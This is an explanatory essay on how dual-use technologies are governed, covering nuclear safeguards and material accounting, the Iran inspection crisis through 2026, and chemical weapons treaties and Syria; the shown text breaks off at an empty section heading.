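# Dual-Use Technology Governance: How Societies Have Controlled Technologies with Civilian and Destructive Uses

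## What makes a technology dual-use, and where it can be controlled

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise destructive ones. The standard example is uranium enrichment, because a plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make the explosive core of a bomb. Industrial chemistry, microbiology and encryption raise the same difficulty in different forms. Governments want the civilian benefits, often badly, so they seldom ban such a technology outright. They try to prevent the destructive use, or at least detect it, while allowing civilian use.

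The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Nuclear controls began after the atomic bombings of 1945, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1993. The dispute over cryptography, the science of secret writing, ran mostly from the mid-1970s, when university researchers began to publish strong methods, to 2000, when the United States relaxed most of its export rules on encryption.

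Official definitions of "dual-use" differ, as Harris, Acton and Lin (2016) show in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. A 2009 European Union regulation covers items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes, and the US Code of Federal Regulations has a similar definition. Both focus on the item, whereas a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences focused on the users, describing a dual-use dilemma in biology because terrorists can misuse the same techniques that others use for human betterment. Analysts at the University of Maryland used a broader definition that included well-meant research that might cause harm by accident.

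Under any of these definitions, nearly everything counts as dual-use. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) start from this point in *Dual Use Deception*, and add that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least a little civilian value. Government lists are similarly broad. Vaynman and Volpe found that two US lists of critical technologies, one from the Defense Department and one from the National Security Council, included almost every modern innovation that might help preserve American superiority. They also cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress and concluded in 2021 that such lists tended to be too broad to guide protection.

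In *Moving beyond "dual use"*, the law scholar Walker-Munro (2025) criticises the term as applied to quantum technology, meaning devices that exploit the behaviour of individual particles to compute, communicate or sense. Walker-Munro argues that the label helps regulators only if it singles out some research for closer scrutiny. Every branch of quantum technology has some defence or intelligence use, so the label covers the whole field. A quantum computer that predicts molecular structures for an antibiotic could also do so for a chemical weapon, and most governments cannot tell which calculations a given machine runs. The European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan also each define the term differently, with different thresholds and permit procedures.

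Walker-Munro's argument seems right about the term "dual-use" but less persuasive about the controls that carry that name. Customs officers check a crate against a list of items and technical thresholds, not against the term itself. Walker-Munro objects to some of the thresholds too, because those for quantum computers describe performance that no machine has reached and perhaps none will. But governments can change a bad threshold without giving up lists. The proposed replacements (a risk measure with several variables, graded responses between "ban" and "allow", and standards from international bodies) would still need somebody to decide which research to look at first. The criticism does show that calling a technology dual-use tells regulators very little about how to control it. They also need to know at which stage anybody could intervene and how much an outsider could see.

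### From knowledge to use

Harris and colleagues count control over access to materials, equipment and knowledge among the aims of governance. Adding the finished product and its use gives five control points, all of which apply to enriched uranium. At each of these stages, someone can refuse access, attach conditions to it or monitor what happens.

Nuclear technology can be controlled at five points: knowledge, materials, equipment, the finished product and its use. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to around ninety for a weapon. A government can classify the designs of enrichment machines, though the underlying physics has been in textbooks for decades. A country that mines uranium can refuse to sell it, or sell only to buyers who accept inspection.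 The equipment is mostly gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders built from specialised parts, and a government can stop its firms from shipping those parts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure and account for the finished product, enriched uranium. That uranium can go into a reactor or a warhead. A treaty can forbid the warhead, and fear of retaliation can discourage anyone from firing it. Harris and colleagues think deterrence, defence and reprisal have played a major part in the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, but that deterrence and reprisal are much less effective against biological and cyber attacks, whose source is hard to identify.

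The civilian and military routes share much of this sequence, which makes control difficult. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1957 CIA report, according to which a country with fairly large reactors and processing facilities needed relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme. As the country's stock of enriched uranium or plutonium grows, it has less left to do, so a control that applies only to the warhead comes late. But nuclear weapons also depended on scarce resources that governments could control at several stages. Walker-Munro lists highly qualified staff, money, closely guarded fuel, shaped explosives and advanced computing. One control could fail without giving a country everything it needed for a weapon. Quantum research has no such series of obstacles, since any state with a well-resourced physics laboratory can take it up.

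Governments usually control equipment through export licences, which they also apply to materials and knowledge. A firm that wants to send a listed good, a piece of software or technical information abroad tells its government what the item is, who will receive it and for what purpose. Officials then grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions. Some rules focus on the recipient. The US Entity List restricts what named foreign organisations may receive, so less depends on whether the item counts as dual-use. Licences govern only transfers, so they do not affect what a recipient already has. Walker-Munro points out that nuclear export controls did nothing to restrain the states that already possessed the technology.

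Artificial intelligence fits this sequence oddly because the finished product is a file. Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make a working copy when combined with the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most releases leave out the training data and the tools used for training. The alternative is hosted access, in which users send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive answers but never the weights. The provider can then turn away a customer, monitor use or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control, because nobody can recall the copies.

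Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to adjust its weights for a particular purpose. A university might fine-tune a model to work in a language the model's developer neglected, while someone else might do it to remove the refusals the developer trained into the model.

### What an outsider can see, and what an inspection gives away

Vaynman and Volpe ask when rival states can agree to limit a weapon whose technology also has civilian uses. Each side has to learn enough to catch the other cheating, but neither wants to disclose so much that it exposes weaknesses elsewhere. Two properties of the technology make it easier or harder to meet both needs.

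The first is distinguishability, how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, how far the military and civilian versions share a development path, whether armies deploy the technology in a recognisable way, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because no merchant vessel carries heavy guns and armour. The purpose of an enrichment plant is much harder to identify. Satellites and spies can find the building, as a US official observed in 1967, but they usually cannot determine what goes on inside without inspection. Low distinguishability therefore pushes states towards more intrusive monitoring, with more visits and access to the plant floor.

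Integration, meaning how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations, determines how much sensitive information inspections expose. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and its cost per unit. An inspector who enters a civilian drone factory to check that nobody there is building armed drones may also learn how the firm designs its power systems, which weak points its products share with other military drones, and how many drones the country could produce in a war. The more widely a technology spreads, the more an inspector can see that has nothing to do with the agreement. By comparison, an inspector at a uranium plant would learn almost nothing about tanks or aircraft.

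| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: agreements need little monitoring, and monitoring exposes little (long-range rockets after 1970) | Cheating is hard to spot, but states can tolerate inspectors (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | Inspections would expose a lot, but states can rely largely on their own intelligence or on restricted visits (warships, aircraft) | The "dead zone": agreements need close inspection, and states cannot accept it (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

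To test this, Vaynman and Volpe identified twenty-four technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era (from about 1760), and checked their selection against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They defined each technology, traced its history, scored its distinguishability and integration as high or low, with separate integration scores for military and civilian life, and then reviewed past attempts to limit it. Where the attributes conflicted, they weighed them by judgement. Five technologies changed character over time and so count twice, making twenty-nine episodes. By their own grading, twenty-three episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

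Vaynman and Volpe left out components, logistics, communications and cryptologic equipment, and means of production. Semiconductors and high-performance computers would have scored low on distinguishability and high on integration, and no treaty limits them. States had little reason to want such a treaty anyway, so including these technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it was. Vaynman and Volpe deserve credit for the exclusion, but it leaves cryptography outside the test. It also matters for Walker-Munro, who applies the framework to quantum computers and recommends keeping their military integration low so that monitoring stays tolerable. Vaynman and Volpe treat integration as something to measure, and a regulator may have little power to keep it low once a machine proves useful.

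The better evidence comes from technologies that moved from one cell of the table to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence could tell the two apart by visible differences. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached their first limits on strategic missiles. Nuclear parity and better satellites came in the same years. Vaynman and Volpe grant that both helped, and one case is not enough to separate their effects from that of the visible differences.

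Space technology moved the opposite way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions, because American officials thought they could recognise an orbiting bomb from the ground. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, so a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Satellites also became part of ordinary military operations and commerce. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that compliance with a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that what inspections disclosed could create an unacceptable risk. Hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union does not fully explain the failure of the talks, since the two governments signed a missile treaty with highly intrusive inspections in 1987.

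The overall tally deserves less weight than these histories, because Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory, set the scores and graded the results, and because more than half the episodes fall in a single cell, conventional arms with many uses. Some of the grading also looks generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support, though no state seems to have tried to limit them by treaty, while hypersonic vehicles, which also have no agreement, count as neutral. For technologies in the dead zone, which they expect to include military AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of trying to limit possession. The control point would then be use, and states would respond only after the damage was done.

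The theory explains chemistry and biology less well. In the summary of results, chemical technology and biological technology after 1953 receive identical scores: low distinguishability, low military integration, and high civilian integration. Yet chemistry is listed among the cases where states can tolerate inspectors, and biology is in the dead zone. This matches the treaties, which established intrusive verification for chemical weapons and none for biological ones. But because the scores are identical, something that neither dimension measures must have helped determine whether states admitted inspectors.

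## Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear plants since 1962. The first American plan for controlling atomic energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, had argued that a treaty against atomic weapons could not provide security if it relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods", because a government that owned an enrichment plant could use it to make bomb material whatever it had signed. The report, written by advisers to the US State Department, therefore called for an international body to own and run the dangerous stages of fuel production.

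Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before any control system began, and it refused to surrender its veto over the punishment of violators. The United States would not disarm first, so the Baruch Plan was never adopted. Harris and colleagues think the 1946 report was extraordinarily prescient, since governments did later lie to inspectors and shut them out. But they also find a gap in its reasoning, because it considered whether inspectors could prevent a country from building a bomb but not whether the risk of exposure might deter the country from trying.

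### From ownership to inspection

For eight years the United States refused to transfer nuclear technology to anyone. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share materials and know-how, and proposed an international agency that would serve mainly as a bank, receiving nuclear material from the nuclear-armed states and distributing it for peaceful projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never took on that role. Its founding statute also let it apply safeguards to nuclear trade when the trading governments asked. These safeguards, which use accounting and inspection to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, became the agency's main work in arms control.

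Nobody had refuted the objections of 1946. Harris and colleagues attribute the American reversal much more to Cold War strategy than to any new assessment of inspection. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, writes that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side. In her account, governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

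The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this offer of help into a general bargain. The treaty let the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals for the time being. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, members promised one another the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian equipment, materials and knowledge, and agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. An American official privately described the disarmament clause as "essentially hortatory". Many states without nuclear weapons still cite the lack of progress on disarmament when they resist stricter inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and in those countries the agency inspects only particular facilities that they acquired through trade.

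### What inspectors do

A country under full safeguards first gives the agency the design of each nuclear plant, beginning with preliminary plans as soon as it decides to build, and reports how much nuclear material the plant holds. The operator divides the plant into areas and keeps an account for each, recording every receipt, shipment and loss. The full accounting procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover ore in a mine.

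Such accounts are possible because uranium and plutonium do not vanish. Outside a reactor, the quantity of each isotope that enters a plant must equal the quantity that leaves plus whatever remains inside. (A computer file has no such property, since copying it leaves the original intact, and proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA therefore tend to count chips.)

The operator then measures the material by weighing containers, gauging the volume of liquid in tanks and sending samples to a laboratory. Inspectors check some of these figures by taking their own samples and measuring radiation from outside the containers. They rarely have time to measure everything, so their assurance is statistical. The task is fairly simple at a power reactor, because inspectors can count the solid fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, because the plant dissolves used reactor fuel in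 acid to extract the plutonium, which then moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid and leaves as a powder.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container or closed reactor shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records what moved. If the seal on a reactor core is intact, inspectors can wait until the next refuelling, sometimes eighteen months later, to check the fuel inside.

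During an inspection, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, calculate how much material should be present, and then count and measure what is there. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the concealment methods they look for. An operator might overstate how much material left as waste, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during the inspection.

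Each year the agency reports its conclusions for every country. If inspectors find a serious breach, the agency's thirty-five-country Board of Governors can declare the country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors cannot physically stop anyone from taking material. Harris and colleagues cite a common comparison of the system to a burglar alarm rather than a lock.

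### How much, and how soon

The agency bases its threshold for alarm on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which uranium-235 makes up at least 20 per cent. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. Harris and colleagues cite critics who consider them too high, because even a fairly unsophisticated country could design a first weapon that needed less.

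The other setting is the timeliness goal, the period within which the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists these goals, which correspond loosely to the agency's estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
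|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

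For the most dangerous materials, the goal is longer than the time a country would need to make weapon parts. A government that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could make finished parts within a month. The estimates assume that it has already built and tested the necessary workshops, and they leave out transport and final assembly, so the real margin may be better than the table suggests. The agency may also relax the goals in countries where it has concluded that nothing is undeclared.

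### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator takes stock and closes the books with one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 380. Then 20 kilograms, or two and a half significant quantities, are unaccounted for. Any difference would call for an investigation at a reactor, where inspectors count whole assemblies, but the operator of a reprocessing plant expects one because every measurement carries some error.

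The IAEA glossary gives 1 per cent as the expected standard error in closing the material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, or 80 kilograms for a throughput of 8,000 kilograms. The missing 20 kilograms are therefore weak evidence of diversion. Even with no diversion, the plant would show a surplus or shortfall at least that large in about four years out of five.

Inspectors have to accept some false alarms when they set the threshold at which a shortfall triggers an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 132 kilograms. Someone who removed exactly 132 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the measured shortfall as to enlarge it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors,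 which brings it to 3.29 standard errors, or about 263 kilograms (33 significant quantities). A theft of 8 kilograms would have roughly a 6 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing.

Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant, and got 246 kilograms. The agency knew about the problem and once worked to a looser target based on what its instruments could detect, but it had dropped the term from its inspection criteria by 1991. Some saw this as a move to stricter standards, while Lyman suspects it hid an embarrassment. The 1 per cent figure has not changed since, although it dates from operating experience in the 1970s and the best plants may now do better.

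More frequent stocktaking would make sudden losses easier to detect. If the plant took stock every week, only about 154 kilograms would pass through between counts. If the standard error depended on throughput alone, it would fall to about 1.5 kilograms, and a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would stand out. But a full stocktake requires cleaning out the equipment and takes about a week. Operators have instead tried near-real-time accounting, in which instruments estimate the material still inside the process, but those estimates have errors of their own. A thief could also take 150 grams a week and have nearly 8 kilograms by the end of the year. Measurement errors that recur every week would not average out over that time.

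Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, collected cases in which plants lost track of plutonium. At a Japanese fuel factory in Tokai, powder stuck inside the equipment until about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for in 1994. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group publicised the dispute, and then spent about $100 million to bring the figure below 10 kilograms. At the reprocessing plant on the same site, the Japanese government admitted in 2003 that a total of 206 kilograms had gone unaccounted for since 1977. It later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste, scraps of fuel cladding and radioactive decay.

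The Thorp plant in Britain is perhaps the most instructive case, because its operator had said that near-real-time accounting was fully working there. A pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium into the building, and roughly eight months passed before anyone noticed. The accounting staff spotted the leak before the safety instruments raised any alarm, which counts in favour of accounting as a check, but they spotted it far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

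### What fills the gap

Lyman does not claim that anybody stole plutonium in these cases, and a thief could not simply carry off the 263 kilograms in the example. A thief would also have to avoid detection by both the accounting and the cameras. Inspectors verify a plant's design to learn the routes by which plutonium could leave, put cameras and seals on those routes, and monitor how the operator runs the process. They also make surprise visits and test samples from the surroundings for traces of undeclared work.

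Critics answer that these extra layers work best where governments cooperate, which is where they are least needed. The designers of the Rokkasho system called "open and full cooperation" between the agency, Japan and the operator the most important factor in its success. To save money, the inspectors there share a laboratory with the company they are checking, which leaves more room for tampering. Lyman had also seen no official statement that the whole system could meet the agency's detection goals at Rokkasho. His paper was a conference draft from 2005, so it cannot show how well the plant's safeguards would perform today.

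Nobody can quantify how well the combined system works, which is a difficulty for both sides. Analysts can calculate the chance that a balance sheet will reveal a loss, but they can hardly calculate the chance that an official will find a way around a camera. The IAEA glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable". Deterrence may not require near-certain detection, since a modest risk of being caught might deter a government that expects sanctions or an attack as a result. A terrorist group that needs one bomb's worth of material could find the same risk acceptable.

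This weakness also affects only a few plants. Harris and colleagues counted ten countries with reprocessing plants, and several of those already have nuclear weapons. At an ordinary enrichment plant, which makes only reactor fuel, inspectors worry more that the operator will rearrange the centrifuges to produce bomb-grade uranium or send material to a secret second plant.

### Iraq and the undeclared plant

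Iraq confirmed the worry about undeclared plants. It had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, and the agency checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme. Western companies had supplied some of its centrifuge parts, which led governments to tighten their export controls.

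The standard safeguards agreement covered all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, but gave inspectors few means of looking for material a government had not declared. Accurate books at the declared plants therefore did not show whether there was nuclear material elsewhere in the country. Harris and colleagues presume that the agreement's drafters thought bomb-material production was too large to hide.

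In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Governments that adopt it report on much more, including uranium mines, trade in specified equipment, and nuclear-related work that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may go to places outside the declared plants, sometimes at short notice. The agency also began to use satellite images, published information and intelligence from member governments. If it finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, whereas earlier it could vouch only for declared material. It first reached this conclusion about a country in 1999.

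By 2014, 118 of the treaty's 184 members without nuclear weapons had the protocol in force, and the agency had reached the wider conclusion for 65. A later IAEA brochure reports 136 states with the protocol. The states outside it matter more than their number suggests, because a government that wants to hide something has an obvious reason not to join, and in 2014 both Iran and Syria were outside. Even where the protocol applies, small centrifuge plants remain very hard to find, and Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded it could not be sure of discovering every hidden activity.

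The newer sources of information also caused a political dispute. Russia objected to the use of intelligence, which came mostly from a few Western governments, and argued that these governments could mislead the agency to justify a war. After the intelligence failures over Iraq in 2003, many other countries found this plausible. The agency replied that it uses such information only where other sources corroborate it.

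Inspectors gathered enough evidence for the board to find North Korea, Iran and Syria in non-compliance. North Korea received its first such finding in 1994 and tested a weapon in 2006, so governments had twelve years to respond and used them poorly. Politics sometimes interfered before the board made a finding. The United States worked to shield its ally South Korea in 2004, and the board delayed its decision on Iran for two years after the evidence was sufficient. Harris and colleagues conclude that governments have more trouble responding to violations than inspectors have detecting them. They also credit safeguards with an important role in keeping nuclear weapons rarer than nuclear technology. That seems likely, but alliances and superpower pressure also helped, and the historical record does not show how much each contributed.

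### Iran since June 2025

Under a 2015 agreement with other powers, now defunct, Iran accepted the most extensive monitoring any country had agreed to, including checks on uranium mines and on the manufacture of centrifuge parts. By 13 June 2025, when Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States later joined, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This stock contained up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that the stock could supply up to ten weapons after further enrichment.

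The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and they have not returned to the bombed sites. They have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the attacks began. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Another war began on 28 February 2026, with new strikes on nuclear sites.

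In June 2026 the agency's board demanded access but did not involve the Security Council, as Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported. The board referred Iran to the council on 9 September, by twenty-three votes to three with eight abstentions. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the council on 27 October that he could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Russia and China, which can each veto a council resolution, had opposed even holding the meeting, as Fakti's *IAEA* noted. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had not closed to them. But in November the agency was still asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards access elsewhere, according to a confidential agency report described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog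 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The lack of verification is not evidence that Iran has taken steps to use the uranium in a bomb. Grossi said that remote monitoring had shown no repair or rebuilding at the damaged plants. Such monitoring can reveal construction on a large site, but not what is inside a few containers in a tunnel. The agency aims to detect a loss of fresh highly enriched uranium within one month. By mid-November 2026, no one outside Iran had been able to confirm where this stock was for seventeen months.

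Iran's refusal is only part of the reason, since the attacks first drove the inspectors out. In a statement that appears in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*, Iran's mission to the agency argued that normal safeguards could not resume "under abnormal circumstances". Grossi answered that no country may suspend its legal obligations on its own. He may well be right about the law, but the agency has no way to enter a site against the owner's will.

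On 15 November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had permanently ended. He added that the request for inspections was probably an attempt to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whatever his motives, the suspicion is not absurd. Vaynman and Volpe noted that a visit to a uranium plant normally reveals little beyond what inspectors came to check, but after an air raid it could show an enemy what it had failed to destroy.

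## Treaties that ban a purpose: chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban germs and chemicals based on the purpose they are meant for. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium because every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, but there is no similarly short list for poisons and germs. Vaynman and Volpe cite an estimate that the chemical industry makes well over 70,000 substances, and hospitals grow dangerous bacteria every day to diagnose patients. A treaty that banned dangerous substances by name would obstruct medicine and industry, and it would miss any invented later.

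The chemical and biological weapons treaties both define what they ban by its purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under the chemical treaty, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel) and domestic law enforcement. The biological treaty forbids microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

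Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the type and quantity of a chemical serve as evidence of it. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but it could not justify keeping several tonnes. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but an air force that drops a cylinder of the same gas on a village has used a chemical weapon. In 2020 the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the chemical treaty, told Syria to declare its sarin and any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited". The treaty's lists of chemicals do not include chlorine (Vaynman and Volpe mistakenly place it on one), so the ban covers it only through the purpose test.

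The same test covers new poisons. In 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and a woman later died. Britain blames Russian operatives, but Russia denies involvement. Members didn't add Novichoks to the treaty's lists until 2019, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Whether tear gas is legal also depends on its purpose, so police may use it against a riot but soldiers may not use it in battle. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using it in battle in Ukraine.

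### Schedules and inspections

The chemical treaty defines the offence by purpose, but inspectors also need a way to choose which of the world's chemical plants to visit. For this, the treaty uses lists of chemicals, called schedules, and production thresholds.

| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers declaration | Yearly amount that opens a site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
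| Schedule 1: few or no civilian uses | Sarin, mustard gas | Nearly any production; no country may hold more than 1 tonne in all | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some civilian uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large civilian uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
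| Unlisted organic chemicals | Thousands of industrial products | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The bottom row covers plants that make harmless products because they may be able to switch to harmful ones. Nerve agents contain phosphorus and often fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so firms that handle these elements tend to have suitable equipment. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

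Each government collects figures from its companies and sends them to the OPCW every year. Britain submitted its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. Inspectors then visit some of the sites, compare what they see with what was declared, and check for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. At an ordinary organic chemical plant, they give five days' notice and normally stay no longer than a day.

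Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to these inspections. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. If inspectors picked sites at random, they would visit each plant about once every twenty-five years. They visit Schedule 1 and 2 sites more often, so they visit other plants less often. Routine inspections alone would therefore be unlikely to catch a company that diverted a small batch to a weapons programme.

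The treaty allows challenge inspections to find hidden plants. Any member may demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. As Vaynman and Volpe explain, negotiators made this tolerable through "managed access", which lets the host lock data in safes and cover sensitive equipment. The host can also keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

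No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure remains untested. A government that requested one and found nothing would be embarrassed, might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and could face a challenge in return. Each year without a request makes the threat of inspection less believable, though supporters can argue that the threat deters cheating without being carried out.

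The treaty has a much better record on declared stockpiles. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last munition, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared, and OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of it. The treaty was not solely responsible, because Congress had ordered the destruction of the older American weapons in 1985. The declarations also did not necessarily cover every weapon. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury nerve agent attack.

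### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 to avert American air strikes, after a suspected chemical attack on a Damascus suburb killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Foreign ships carried the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

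Syrian forces continued their chemical attacks, using sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), and the United States responded to both with air strikes. In 2020 OPCW investigators held the Syrian air force responsible for three further attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 OPCW members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had imposed this penalty on any member. Asharq Al-Awsat reported eighty-seven votes in favour, fifteen against (including Russia, China and Iran) and thirty-four abstentions. The suspension was unlikely to persuade a government fighting for survival to give up its remaining weapons, and Russia could veto anything stronger in the UN Security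 Council.

From 2014 onwards, OPCW inspectors identified twenty-six gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, nineteen of which were still unresolved in April 2026 (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). But they could not make President Bashar al-Assad's government tell them the truth, and they made real progress only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The OPCW now has information on more than a hundred locations that may have been part of the programme, in addition to the twenty-six that Syria had declared.

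In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and in June Syria's new government added a production facility and two storage sites to the country's old declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Newsday, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of forty-two aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. The work is slow even with a cooperative government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could examine them, and safety threats forced OPCW staff to leave the country in March 2026.

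The treaty seems to have done some good in Syria, although the case is sometimes cited as proof that it failed. Without it, 1,300 tonnes of chemicals would have stayed within reach of an army willing to use them. But the case shows that the treaty works mainly on governments that have decided to disarm or that fear a greater threat than the OPCW. Syria gave up most of its arsenal under a credible threat of bombing, and the rest came to light after a revolution.

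### A ban without inspectors

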